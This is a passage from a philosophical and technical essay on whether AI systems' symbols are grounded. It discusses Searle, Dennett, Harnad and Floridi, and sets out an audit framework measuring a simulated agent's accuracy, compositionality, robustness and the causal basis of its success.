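Evidence can come in degrees even when the thing it supports does not, as with the hormone level in a pregnancy test. Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 have a certain disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 9 who have the disease and 50 who don't will test positive, so someone with a positive result has a 15% chance of having it. A second, independent positive raises the chance to 77%, although the patient's condition hasn't changed between the tests. The percentage measures how likely the patient is to have the disease,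 not the degree to which they have it.

Audit results could work the same way. A robot that interprets words accurately, in many conditions and for the right causal reasons is more likely to be grounded than one that doesn't. But stronger evidence that a robot is grounded doesn't mean that it has more grounding.

Unclear evidence is also easy to misread. Søgaard points out that a model that has learned to tell nouns from verbs may look much like one that has learned to tell things from processes. If an auditor can't determine which of these a model has learned, that doesn't show that the model is in a state halfway between grammar and meaning.

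One way to distinguish uncertainty from degree is to imagine having all the evidence. With complete evidence, the chance that the patient has the disease would become 0 or 1. But if a robot misinterprets a fifth of all commands under the kitchen lamp, further testing only makes that figure more precise. Its robustness is a matter of degree, not of anyone's uncertainty. Supporters of an all-or-nothing core can accept this, but they will say that robustness is how well the robot uses symbols that are already about something, just as a disease can be mild or severe in people who all definitely have it.

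The medical comparison therefore shows that graded measurements don't imply graded grounding, but it doesn't show that grounding is all-or-nothing. Some conditions, such as a measles infection, are close to being either present or absent, while others, such as high blood pressure, are ranges that doctors have marked off on a continuous scale. Deciding which kind grounding resembles requires an account of what grounding is.

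### Better answers without grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, combine a measure of performance that can improve with a flat denial of grounding. They compare two ways of getting from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult texts and interpret them, or can prompt a language model and interpret its output. For a person in situation h, the model's answer is sound if

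P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here P_AI(h) is the set of claims a person would take from the model's output, and P_human(h) is the set an ideally informed person could draw from reliable texts. The claim "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is sound because it is in the human set, while "Canberra is the largest city in Australia" is a hallucination because it is not. Soundness differs from truth, because reliable texts can be mistaken and an unsupported claim can be true by luck.

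Floridi and colleagues recommend that developers use better data, tools and checking to enlarge the set of situations in which a model is sound, but hold that doing so doesn't bring the model closer to being grounded. Their diagram of the human side includes a further arrow, x: H → W, for a person's direct experience of the world. The model's route has no such arrow, and no amount of text adds even part of one. They conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded.

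This conclusion assumes that grounding requires direct access to the world, which the example of uranium challenges. Floridi and colleagues can reply that a person who has only read about uranium has seen and handled many other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that the complete lack of direct contact sets language models apart from people, but deny that it rules out reference. The argument is about models that work on text. Researchers now train some models on camera images and robot movements, and whether these have direct access to the world is a separate question.

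In a 2025 post commenting on this paper, Harnad agrees that language models lack grounding but calls the experience arrow "a pale abstraction". He holds that a learner must be able to act on things as well as experience them. He adds that the source of a definition doesn't need grounding, so a chatbot with no grounded words could teach a person what a zebra is.

Harnad's view is stricter than that of Coelho Mollo and Millière, but it is easier to express in degrees. Harnad mentions learners who "have approached or reached" the thousand or so words that they must ground directly. A robot that had learned 300 categories by handling things would have made some progress, while a language model would have made none. Like Searle, Harnad allows for degrees above zero but places language models at zero.

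### Original and derived intentionality

Floridi and colleagues call a language model's apparent competence "derivative" of human experience. The word also appears in an older dispute about intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle contrasts three remarks. "I am thirsty" reports a state that is really about drinking. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" has meaning only because people use it to express such states. "My lawn is thirsty" is just a figure of speech. Philosophers call the intentionality of the thirst original, or intrinsic, and that of the French sentence derived. Searle thinks that a computer's symbols have at most derived intentionality.

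Daniel Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. A new owner moves it to Panama, where a quarter-balboa coin triggers the same state. At first, that state is an error when a balboa triggers it. Once people choose and keep the machine because it accepts the local coin, the same state counts as correct. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and there may be no exact day on which the state's meaning changed. Dennett argues that human thoughts also get their content from functions, which in our case come from natural selection, so our intentionality is derived as well.

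On Searle's view, improving a system's derived meaning never produces original meaning, so a system could have an excellent profile and still have no meaning of its own. Dennett denies that there is any original meaning for such a system to lack, and his drinks machine example suggests that the boundaries of meaning can be blurred.

Like Searle, Coelho Mollo and Millière want meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter, but like Dennett, they explain it by selection. They also separate two questions that are easily confused when meaning is called "derivative": where a state's meaning came from, and whether the state has any meaning apart from what interpreters give it. A child gets the word "uranium" from a teacher, but the child's later thoughts about uranium don't depend on the teacher's interpretation of them. Showing that language models owe their competence to people therefore answers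 only the first question.

In 2005, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed a further requirement, the "zero semantical commitment condition", that an explanation of where meaning comes from must not presuppose meaning. The explanation may not start with meanings built into the system or rely on someone who already understands to supply them from outside. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions to the symbol grounding problem and concluded that all of them broke this rule.

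Tuning on human ratings appears to violate the condition, because the raters already know what the answers mean. On a strict reading, a teacher who corrects a child would violate it too. The condition therefore makes most sense as a limit on explanations of how meaning first arises. It is less plausible as a test of whether a particular learner's words mean anything, since nearly everyone learns words from people who already understand them.

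### Three replies on behalf of an audit

An auditor also supplies meanings from outside, in the form of the standard. Quigley and Maynard answer that the standard is for evaluating a claim that a system is grounded, and they leave it to others to explain how the system became grounded. A system can pass the audit even if the best available explanation of its success presupposes meaning. They also admit that agreement with the standard might show only that a system conforms to the meanings an analyst assigned to it. Their reply leaves open whether meaning has an all-or-nothing core.

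They also present the audit as what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for some purpose. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap asks that the new concept be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, as far as possible, simple. Replacing "warm" with temperature turned a rough classification into a scale without anyone first having to prove that warmth was really a number. Likewise, the audit is useful if it distinguishes a robot that misunderstands words from one that can't combine them.

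This reply treats the choice between a yes-or-no concept of grounding and a graded one as a decision about which works better, so it gives the binary view no special authority. It doesn't prove that grounding comes in degrees. Critics can object that it changes the subject. P. F. Strawson compared Carnap's method to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. An engineer who wants to repair a robot has no reason to mind the change, but it doesn't yet tell us whether the robot means anything by "red". Carnap's own requirement that a new concept be similar to the one it replaces gives this objection some force, because a concept that left out aboutness altogether would be a poor replacement for grounding.

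A third option is to include the essential condition in the profile as a requirement that a system must meet whatever its other results. This accepts the binary view, at least for any claim that depends on the requirement. Quigley and Maynard's strong claim already has a requirement of this kind, that a system acquire its own mechanisms, although it concerns where the mechanisms came from and not whether they are about anything.

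Supporters of a core would still have to agree on which condition is essential, and there are more candidates than the ones above. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that expressions have many possible interpretations, and that only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can settle which is correct. It concludes that language models' words have no meaning because the models lack these attitudes. Evan Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), ties meaning to life, on the grounds that things matter to an organism that has to keep itself alive.

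| Proposed gate | Supporter | Would a chatbot trained only on text pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for carrying information | Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, if its tuning rewarded true answers |
| Unmediated access to the world | Floridi and colleagues | No |
| Enough categories learned by acting on things | Harnad | No |
| A speaker's intentions | *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* | No |
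| Being an organism | Thompson | No |
| The causal powers of a brain | Searle | No |

The gates also differ in how easily an auditor could apply them. Harnad's requires counting categories, and whether a system is an organism is usually obvious. Selection requires evidence about training that can be hard to get. Quigley and Maynard found that the mechanisms in their two audited systems contribute to success now, but could not confirm that training kept them for that reason. If selection were the gate, an auditor could not tell whether either system is grounded at all, however good its other results. Searle's gate is the hardest to apply because nobody knows which of the brain's causal powers produce understanding, so an auditor could only mark it "not assessed".

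## How accuracy, robustness and composition are measured

An auditor can measure how well a given system interprets a given set of symbols without settling the dispute over an essential condition. Quigley and Maynard compare the interpretation the system produces with the one it ought to produce for the same symbols. The simulated agent that fails on "red west" knows only six words, so a reader can check many of its results by hand.

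The agent moves around a flat world. Two of its words, RED and BLUE, name landmarks at (8, 8) and (2, 2). The other four, NORTH, SOUTH, EAST and WEST, name steps of one unit. Pairing a colour with a direction gives eight commands. The agent should add the step to the landmark, so RED NORTH means (8, 8) + (0, 1) = (8, 9).

Quigley and Maynard trained the agent by reinforcement learning over 20,000 episodes. The agent received more reward the closer it came to the right point, and a bonus for ending within 0.5 units of it. The training included the single words and six of the commands. They withheld RED WEST and BLUE EAST to test how the agent would handle new combinations.

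### From symbols to meanings

The agent handles a command in two stages. An encoder, Φ, turns the words into an internal state. In this agent, the encoder is a small neural network that reads one word at a time and updates a list of 64 numbers. A readout, A, then turns those numbers into a meaning, which here is a point in the plane. The agent's interpretation of a symbol σ is therefore

g(σ) = A(Φ(σ))

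The first version of the framework had another stage between these two in which representations became concepts. No test could distinguish that stage from the readout, so nothing is lost by leaving it out of the current definitions.

The standard, I, assigns each symbol the meaning it should have. For example, I(RED) is (8, 8). The standard can leave out symbols that have no settled meaning in the situation.

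The auditor must also declare a distance, d, between meanings. For the agent, d is the straight-line distance between two points. Other tasks need other distances. If a household robot has to outline a mug in a camera image, the auditor can divide the area that the robot's outline shares with the correct one by the area that the two cover together, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect outline then has a distance of 0, and one that misses the mug completely has a distance of 1.

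Some of the reasoning below depends on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Some familiar measures break this rule. For example, researchers often compare word vectors by taking 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which gives 0.29 for a turn of 45 degrees and 1.00 for a turn of 90 degrees. Two 45-degree turns that together make the 90-degree turn therefore add up to less than 0.6. The angle itself obeys the triangle inequality.

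### What the auditor declares first

A system can do well in one situation and badly in another, so Quigley and Maynard attach four declarations, written E = (k, t, U, P), to every result.

| Declaration | A robot asked for the red mug | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Context (k) | This kitchen, its layout and lighting, and who is speaking | A flat world with two landmarks |
| Type of meaning (t) | Which object the words pick out | Which point the words pick out |
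| Disturbances (U) | Mumbled words, typing errors, dim light | Small changes to the agent's internal state |
| Reference population (P) | Kitchens that the robot has never seen | The eight commands, all equally likely |

The meaning of many words depends on context. "Here" refers to wherever the speaker is, and a tall child may be shorter than a short adult.

Meaning can be extensional (about things in the world), inferential (about what follows from what) or social (about commitments and norms), and one word can have all three types. A system might correctly infer from "they are married" that neither person is single but misjudge what the two owe each other, which an audit of inference alone would not reveal.

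Disturbances used to test robustness should not change the right answer. Misspelling "west" as "wesr" is a fair test, but replacing it with "east" is not, because an agent that then goes east has followed the command correctly. If a disturbance does change the right answer, the auditor has to change the standard to match.

The choice of population can change a result even when the system stays the same. The agent succeeds on all six commands from its training and on one of the two withheld commands, which makes seven of the eight overall. All three success rates are correct, each for a different population of commands.

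### Accuracy

The error on a symbol or a combination of symbols is the distance between the system's interpretation and the standard:

error(σ) = d(g(σ), I(σ))

Quigley and Maynard report accuracy separately for single symbols and for combinations. The agent interprets single words accurately. It interprets RED as (8.034, 7.955), which is 0.056 from the landmark. Its largest error on any word is 0.098, for WEST, which it interprets as (−1.077, −0.062) instead of (−1, 0).

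It is also accurate on the commands it practised, with errors below 0.08. Its errors on the withheld commands are larger, at 0.318 for BLUE EAST and 0.580 for RED WEST. A command passes if its error is at most 0.5, so BLUE EAST passes and RED WEST fails.

An auditor then has to summarize the errors. For the agent, Quigley and Maynard take the largest one, which makes sense for six words and eight commands. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single odd word could decide the result. They therefore also allow a rule that most items must meet:

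Pr[error(σ) ≤ b] ≥ 1 − α

Here b is the largest acceptable error and α is the share of items that may exceed it. If α is 0.05, a system can pass even if its error exceeds b on 5% of its words. That might be harmless if those words are names of rare birds, but not if one of them is "stop". The formula treats all items alike unless the auditor gives some more weight in the population.

### Composition

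To isolate how a system puts words together, the auditor compares its interpretation of a phrase with what the declared rule would produce from its own interpretations of the words:

deviation = d( g(f(σ₁, σ₂)), F(g(σ₁), g(σ₂)) )

In this formula, f joins two symbols and F combines their meanings. For the agent, f puts a colour before a direction and F is addition. The formula does not include the standard, so the system's score does not fall if it has the wrong meaning for a word, provided it uses that meaning consistently.

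RED WEST shows how this works. Three points matter:

| Point | How to get it | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | (8, 8) + (−1, 0) | (7, 8) |
| The sum of the agent's own interpretations | (8.034, 7.955) + (−1.077, −0.062) | (6.957, 7.893) |
| The agent's interpretation of the command | The network's output for RED WEST | (7.518, 8.260) |

The distances between them are:

- from the agent's interpretation to the right answer, √(0.518² + 0.260²) = 0.580
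- from the sum to the right answer, √(0.043² + 0.107²) = 0.115
- from the agent's interpretation to the sum, √(0.561² + 0.367²) = 0.670

The sum is well within the limit of 0.5, but the agent went only about half as far west as it should have and drifted north. The small errors on the two words could not have offset the deviation of 0.670. By the triangle inequality, the error on the command had to be at least 0.670 − 0.115 = 0.555, which is already over the limit.

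The agent combines the words much better in the commands it practised. Its deviation is 0.011 on RED NORTH and no more than 0.062 on any of the six practised commands, compared with 0.317 on BLUE EAST, the other withheld command.

This measurement also corrects an earlier diagnosis. In the first version of the paper, Quigley and Maynard audited a less-trained agent that also failed RED WEST, and they blamed its poor grasp of RED, on which its error was 0.231. The current agent's error on RED is a quarter of that, but it still fails RED WEST, so learning the word better was not enough to fix the command.

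The agent uses the direction words, although it uses WEST badly here. When Quigley and Maynard restricted the network to the first word of each command, it treated RED NORTH exactly like RED and stopped about a unit short. All seven commands that had succeeded before now failed, so the success rate fell by 0.875. This drop is the evidence that this part of the network currently contributes to success.

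### Choosing the rule of combination

Researchers measured composition in similar ways before this framework. In *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, Andreas (2019) studied networks that invent a code for describing coloured shapes to each other. Nobody knows in advance which part of such a code means "blue", so Andreas searched for the meanings of the parts that, when combined by a chosen rule, best reproduced the whole messages. The remaining error was the measure. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) instead took the representations of the parts from a language model and searched for the rule that best predicted the representation of the phrase.

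Quigley and Maynard fix both the parts and the rule, which is stricter than searching for parts that fit the commands. Suppose an agent interprets RED on its own as (5, 5), but treats it as (8, 8) in every command. A search would find parts that fit perfectly, so the error would be zero. With the parts fixed, the deviation would be large, because the agent's interpretation of RED on its own does not match what RED contributes to a command.

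However, a large deviation may mean only that the auditor declared the wrong rule. Someone who understands "red herring" as a misleading clue deviates widely from any rule that combines redness with fish. An auditor could raise the acceptable deviation so that idioms pass, but real mistakes would then pass too. Quigley and Maynard instead recommend separate rules for such expressions.

Those rules need a justification independent of the system's own answers. Andreas proves that if every input has its own structure and the evaluator may choose any rule, some rule always gives an error of zero. The evaluator only has to define the combination of RED and WEST as whatever the system produced for RED WEST. Every system would then count as perfectly compositional, so the measurement could not distinguish between them.

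### Zero deviation and homomorphism

If the deviation is zero for every combination, then

g(f(σ₁, σ₂)) = F(g(σ₁), g(σ₂))

always holds. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism. It makes no difference whether one joins the symbols and then interprets the result, or interprets the symbols and then joins their meanings. Counting letters is a simple case. "Red" has three letters and "west" has four. Joining the words and counting gives seven, and so does counting each word and adding.

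Letter counting also shows that this property does not guarantee accuracy. It is perfectly consistent, but "red" does not mean three. An agent that had swapped RED and BLUE but added the steps correctly would have a deviation of zero, yet it would interpret RED WEST as (1, 2), which is 8.5 units from the right answer. An agent that interpreted every word and command as (0, 0) would also have a deviation of zero, because (0, 0) + (0, 0) = (0, 0).

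To rule out such cases, the system must also get single words right. Quigley and Maynard prove that a system with no error on single symbols and no deviation on any combination agrees with the standard on every expression in the language. The proof starts with single words, which are correct by assumption. A two-word phrase is then correct because the system applies the correct rule to two correct meanings. Longer phrases are correct for the same reason, since their parts have already been shown to be correct.

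The proof requires each expression to have only one structure. "Old men and women" has two, depending on whether the women are old, so the auditor would have to treat it as two expressions. The proof also requires the standard itself to follow the declared rule, which idioms break.

Real systems are never exact, but a similar result holds for small errors. Suppose the rule is addition, every word has an error of at most ε, and every deviation is at most δ. By the triangle inequality, the error on a two-word command is at most

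2ε + δ

For the six commands from the agent's training, this gives 2 × 0.098 + 0.062 = 0.258. So an auditor who knew only the errors on the words and the deviations could have worked out that all six would succeed. The same calculation for BLUE EAST gives 0.513, just over the limit, so its success was not guaranteed.

The bound grows with the length of the expression. If the agent combined the words of an n-word command equally well, the error could be as large as nε + (n − 1)δ, which passes 0.5 at four words. Other rules can magnify errors faster. An agent that understood "ten times WEST" by multiplying its own WEST by ten would turn an error of 0.098 into one of 0.98, even if it followed the rule exactly.

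### Withheld combinations

Systematicity is the share of withheld combinations that the system interprets well enough:

β = (withheld combinations with an error of at most τ) / (all withheld combinations)

The tolerance, τ, is 0.5 for the agent, so β is 1/2. Unlike deviation, systematicity compares the system with the standard. It depends on whether the answer is right, not on how the system reached it.

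One reason to measure both is that a system can combine familiar parts neatly without handling new combinations well. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found consistent evidence of compositional representations in neural networks, even though many earlier studies found that such networks generalize poorly to new combinations. It suggests that networks may develop compositional representations only for the combinations they have encountered. The agent fits this description, since its deviations are several times larger on both withheld commands than on any command it practised.

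In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) found a related gap in models that solve Sudoku-like puzzles from images. A model trained only for what they call grounding failed to generalize to new symbols, relations and chains of reasoning, while a model also trained to reason in several steps did well. They conclude that grounding is necessary for generalization but not sufficient. However, their "grounding-only" model learned to produce the whole solution in a single step, so the two models differed in more than whether they had learned to reason with symbols they could already recognize. The agent is a clearer example of this gap because its interpretations of the single words are available for comparison.

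Withholding a combination of operations is also difficult because training may already cover the same transformation in another form. Suppose a system learns to transform coloured grids, and the auditor withholds "flip left to right, then flip top to bottom". This has the same result as rotating the grid 180 degrees, so if training included that rotation, the withheld combination is not a new transformation. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) checked for this problem in a study of networks that pass each other coded rules. Only 6 of the 212 withheld pairs of operations produced a transformation that training had not already covered. The study therefore tested generalization on combinations of three operations, where 100 of 300 were new.

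The agent's two withheld commands pass this check. RED WEST leads to (7, 8) and BLUE EAST to (3, 2), and no other command leads to either point. The agent had also practised WEST with BLUE and EAST with RED, so each withheld command is a new combination of familiar words.

### A second agent that passes

Quigley and Maynard trained another agent with the same design and the same withheld commands. Over 3,000 episodes, they gave it the correct coordinates and adjusted the network to reduce the squared error, instead of rewarding it for good moves. This supervised agent passed both withheld commands.

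| Measurement | Agent trained by reward | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error on a single word | 0.098 | Below 0.009 |
| Errors on the six commands from training | Below 0.08 | Below 0.06 |
| Errors on the two withheld commands | 0.318 and 0.580 | 0.337 and 0.458 |
| Largest deviation on the commands from training | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| Deviations on the two withheld commands | 0.317 and 0.670 | 0.334 and 0.458 |
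| Systematicity (β) | 1/2 | 1 |

Going by systematicity alone, the supervised agent has learned to combine words and the other agent has only half learned to. But the deviations show that neither adds the words properly in new commands. The supervised agent's deviations on the withheld commands are about six and eight times its largest deviation on the commands it practised, and it passes because they are still just within the tolerance.

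The supervised agent interprets single words almost perfectly, so adding those interpretations together would have brought it within 0.02 of the right answer on any command. Nearly all of its error on the withheld commands therefore comes from how it combines the words, which is why the errors and deviations in its column are almost the same.

The jump in systematicity from 1/2 to 1 also exaggerates the difference between the agents. It comes from a single command, on which one agent missed by 0.580 and the other by no more than 0.458. Splitting a scale into two categories loses information, as MacCallum and colleagues describe, and the effect is large here because there are only two items.

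### Robustness

To measure robustness, the auditor disturbs the system and records how far its interpretation moves. For each item, the relevant figure is the largest movement that any disturbance up to a given size can cause. If r is the internal state for that item and u is a disturbance, this is

worst(r, ε) = max d(A(r), A(u(r))), over all u of size at most ε

The auditor then takes a quantile over the items to get the robustness curve, ω(ε). Its value is the smallest that at least a share 1 − α of the items stay within. If the curve is low and rises slowly, the system's interpretations shift only a little when conditions get a little worse. A sudden jump means that the system copes up to some point, after which its interpretations change completely.

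Suppose a robot reaches for ten objects, and the worst lighting change of a given size moves its hand by 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 60 centimetres. With α at 0.1, ω is 9 centimetres, because nine of the ten shifts are no larger than that. The 60-centimetre shift does not affect ω, so an auditor who cares about it has to choose a smaller α or report it separately.

Taking the worst disturbance for each item makes this measure much stricter than adding random noise. The agent's readout is linear, so Quigley and Maynard could calculate its worst case exactly. A change of size ε in the 64 numbers moves the agent's interpretation by up to 1.680 × ε, whatever the command. A change of size 0.5 can therefore move it by up to 0.840 units, while 256 random changes of that size moved it by an average of 0.095.

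The gap comes from the number of dimensions. The readout reduces 64 numbers to two coordinates, so it ignores most of the directions in which those numbers can change. A random change is spread over all the directions, and typically only about an eighth of its length lies along the one with the greatest effect, whereas someone who knew that direction could put the whole change there.

A change of 0.5 in the worst direction is enough to make any of the seven successful commands fail, but an average random change would leave all seven successful. The six commands from training have errors below 0.08, so it takes a movement of at least 0.42 to make one of them fail. Even in the worst direction, that requires a change of at least 0.42 / 1.680 = 0.25.

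Which figure matters more depends on the cause of the disturbance, because an attacker would choose the most harmful direction, while electrical noise would hit it only by chance. Quigley and Maynard define robustness by the worst case, but a sample of random disturbances can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst one found. In their first version, they added random noise once, to the internal state for the word RED, and recorded a movement of 0.176. They took this as a sign that the readout dampened disturbances to about a third of their size, but the current audit shows that a readout of this kind can also amplify them.

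The result also depends on where the disturbance enters. Quigley and Maynard estimated a movement of 0.240 for changes of size 0.5 to the numbers that represent each word before the network combines them. Under a rule that an interpretation may move no further than the size of the disturbance, the agent would pass for changes to its words and fail for changes to its later internal state. The estimate for words is less secure because it treats the network as linear near each command, which is only approximately true for changes this large. The sizes of the two disturbances are also not directly comparable, since 0.5 may be a large change to one set of numbers and a small change to the other.

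For a system that works directly on written symbols, the start of the curve may be uninformative. The smallest possible edit changes one letter, so any smaller disturbance changes nothing, and ω is zero there for every such system. The curve becomes useful at the first possible edit, where the meaning may change greatly, as when "now" becomes "not".

### The evidence from two small agents

The flat world avoids most of the difficulties of measuring meaning. Every command has exactly one right answer, straight-line distance is the obvious metric, and addition is the correct rule of composition by construction. The auditor can test every command and calculate the worst disturbance exactly. None of this is true of a language model that answers questions about promises. The agents therefore show that a system can score well on one measurement and badly on another, and that the difference is informative,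 but they don't show how often this happens in larger systems.

Quigley and Maynard also trained each agent only once, from one random starting point, or seed. Another seed might produce an agent that passes RED WEST or fails both withheld commands. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that results from one seed can be misleading. In its first set of runs, performance on new combinations seemed to level off as supervision increased, and then to jump. After every run was repeated with two more seeds, the average rose steadily and the plateau disappeared. Two of the 24 runs failed to learn the task, although their training error was low.

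The agent in the first version of the framework also passed BLUE EAST and failed RED WEST, with errors of 0.442 and 0.682. This is weak evidence that RED WEST is the harder command for agents trained by reward. But that agent trained for only 3,000 episodes, so this was not a repeat of the same experiment.

Two withheld commands are too few to estimate a rate. Systematicity can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and if the two commands were a random sample from a larger set, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%. A language with ten colours and ten directions would have 100 commands, so an auditor could withhold 30 and still train the system on every word.

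Quigley and Maynard set only two pass marks for this audit: a maximum error of 0.5 for a single command, and a minimum drop of 0.10 in the success rate when they disabled part of the network. They set no acceptable value for overall accuracy, compositional deviation, systematicity or robustness. A different error limit would change which commands pass. The agent therefore passes the ablation test, but its other results are reported without a pass or fail verdict.

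## Causal basis: present contribution and past selection

A robot can respond correctly for reasons that have little to do with what the words mean. If a programmer gives it a table of every command the auditor will use, with the right response to each, it will be perfectly accurate, but only because the programmer understood the commands. A robot trained in kitchens where the red mug always hangs on the leftmost hook may learn to reach for that hook and ignore colour. It would then be perfectly accurate until someone moved the mug.

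Psychologists faced this problem long before there were robots. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was responding to tiny movements people made as the taps approached the right number.

Quigley and Maynard therefore ask three more questions about any mechanism that seems to explain a system's success:

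- Does it belong to the system or to the auditor's instrument, and who produced it?
- Does success fall when the auditor switches it off?
- Did learning, evolution or design keep it because it contributed to success?

The last two questions can have different answers. Noses hold up glasses, but they were not selected for that. Goose bumps trap warm air in the fur of other mammals, which helps explain why they were selected, but they do almost nothing for people now.

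### Whose mechanism it is

The question of ownership, which I will call provenance, has to be answered separately for each component, because one audit can mix parts from several sources.

| Component | Where it comes from | Credit to the system |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated agent's encoder and readout | The agent's own training | Can support a strong claim |
| The audited word vectors | Their own training on text | Can support a strong claim |
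| A dictionary that a programmer wrote into a robot | Design | A weak claim at most |
| Weights copied from another model | Import | A weak claim at most |
| The averaging of an adjective's vector with a noun's | The auditor | None, because it is part of the instrument |

A weak claim requires only that the mechanism operates inside the system, while a strong claim also requires that the system acquired it for itself.

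The boundary matters most when an auditor trains a separate program, called a probe, to read a model's internal states. If a probe can recover a city's location from the state that the city's name produces, the state contains some information about the location. But the probe's training contributed to this result, which doesn't yet show that the model itself uses the information.

Current AI agents make the boundary harder to draw because they may combine a language model with stored memories, search and programs that they run. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the meaning then belongs to the model, to a planning module or to the whole loop. An auditor will give the system credit for the search tool if they treat the whole loop as the system, but not if they treat only the model as the system.

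### Switching a mechanism off

The measure of present contribution is the average causal effect (ACE) of a mechanism M:

ACE(M) = Pr(success | do(M = on)) − Pr(success | do(M = off))

The word "do" means that the auditor sets the mechanism instead of waiting for it to be off. If a robot's colour detector shuts down only in the dark, the robot will perform badly whenever the detector is off, but the darkness may be the cause. The probabilities are averages over a population of situations that the auditor has declared.

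That population can be different from the one for the rest of the audit. In particular, the auditor can break the link between the right answer and an incidental cue, as Pfungst did by using questioners who didn't know the answer. Imagine three robots that each have a colour detector and choose among mugs on four hooks:

- The first relies on colour alone, and guesses if the detector is off.
- The second always reaches for the leftmost hook.
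- The third relies on colour, but reaches for the leftmost hook if the detector is off.

The red mug is always on the leftmost hook in ordinary kitchens, but in the decoupled kitchens it is equally likely to be on any of the four hooks.

| Robot | Ordinary kitchens: detector on / off | ACE | Decoupled kitchens: detector on / off | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 100% / 25% | 0.75 | 100% / 25% | 0.75 |
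| Position only | 100% / 100% | 0 | 25% / 25% | 0 |
| Colour, then position | 100% / 100% | 0 | 100% / 25% | 0.75 |

In ordinary kitchens the last two robots have identical results, although only one of them uses colour, but their results differ when the mugs are moved. Quigley and Maynard used the same population for the intervention as for everything else in their own two audits, so neither audit included a decoupled test.

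The third robot also shows how redundancy can hide a contribution. The same can happen when the backup is a second detector rather than an incidental cue. If a robot has two cameras, each with its own colour detector, switching off either detector alone may change nothing, although switching off both reduces success by 0.75 even in decoupled kitchens. An auditor who tested the detectors only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Mechanisms that could replace each other therefore need to be tested together as well as separately.

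A crude ablation causes the opposite error. Cutting a robot's power reduces its success to zero, but this doesn't show that the robot's grasp of "red" lies in its battery. The same error can be less obvious in a neural network. If an auditor sets a whole layer to zero, later layers get inputs unlike any they received in training, and they may fail even if the zeroed layer had nothing to do with the word being tested.

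Quigley and Maynard intervened on the simulated agent in two ways. First, they limited it to the first word of each command. Then they tried a narrower intervention, letting the network process a second word but replacing the direction with zeros. The success rate fell by 0.875 both times. The equal drops make it more likely that the agent needs the direction, but both interventions also disturb other processing. Replacing the internal representation of NORTH with that of SOUTH would be more informative. If the agent then went south, the auditor would know that the representation carries the direction, not just that the network stops working without it.

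### What a mechanism is for

A mechanism's present contribution doesn't show why the mechanism is there. Philosophers usually explain that with the selected-effects theory, the view of function behind teleosemantics. Ruth Millikan developed an influential version in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On this theory, something can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, since animals have hearts only because earlier hearts pumped. Similarly, most sperm never fertilize an egg, even though that is their function.

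Millikan's theory also covers things that people and animals learn, but its central examples involve reproduction. In 2017, Justin Garson proposed a generalized version that gives more weight to retention. If a brain keeps one connection between neurons and loses a competing one because the first did something useful, the surviving connection can have a function without having been copied. Garson requires the competitors to belong to a population in which they affect each other's chances, because otherwise hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach would have the function of being hard.

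Some philosophers of biology reject the selected-effects approach. Ratti and Germain (2021), in *A Relic of Design*, argue that physiologists inherited their talk of functions from a time when people thought organisms were designed, and that selected effects fail to capture how physiologists use it. William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin proposed natural selection. An auditor who agrees with Ratti and Germain can still measure present contribution, but will see no reason to require a selection history for grounding.

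### Whether gradient descent selects

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent. If s is the list of a network's weights, L is its error on some training examples, and η is a small number, each step replaces s with

s − η∇L

The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it from the weights moves them towards lower error. It is unclear whether this counts as selection, because no rival networks compete and none are discarded.

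*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, but one that differs crucially from evolution because mutations are random, while training moves the weights in a direction that reduces error. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) makes this difference look less important. Neuroevolution, in its simplest form, makes small random changes to a network and keeps those that do not make it worse. Averaged over many runs, the weights follow the same path as in gradient descent, and the match improves as the random changes get smaller.

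I don't think this settles the matter, because two processes can follow the same path for different reasons. Suppose one hiker heads for a valley by taking random steps and going back after every uphill one, while another reads the slope from a map. They may take much the same route on average, but only the first has rejected any steps.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection doesn't need a population. He sets three conditions: a system's features vary, some states last longer than others, and each state is about as persistent as the states just before it. He illustrates this with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters each. At one random guess per second, finding the right phrase would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, with a single lock and no competitors.

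According to Arthur, a network in training meets these conditions. Its weights vary because each training step uses a random sample of examples. They change less when the error is near its minimum, and each step is small. He accepts that the variation is biased towards improvement, but compares this to selective breeding, where people also control the variation.

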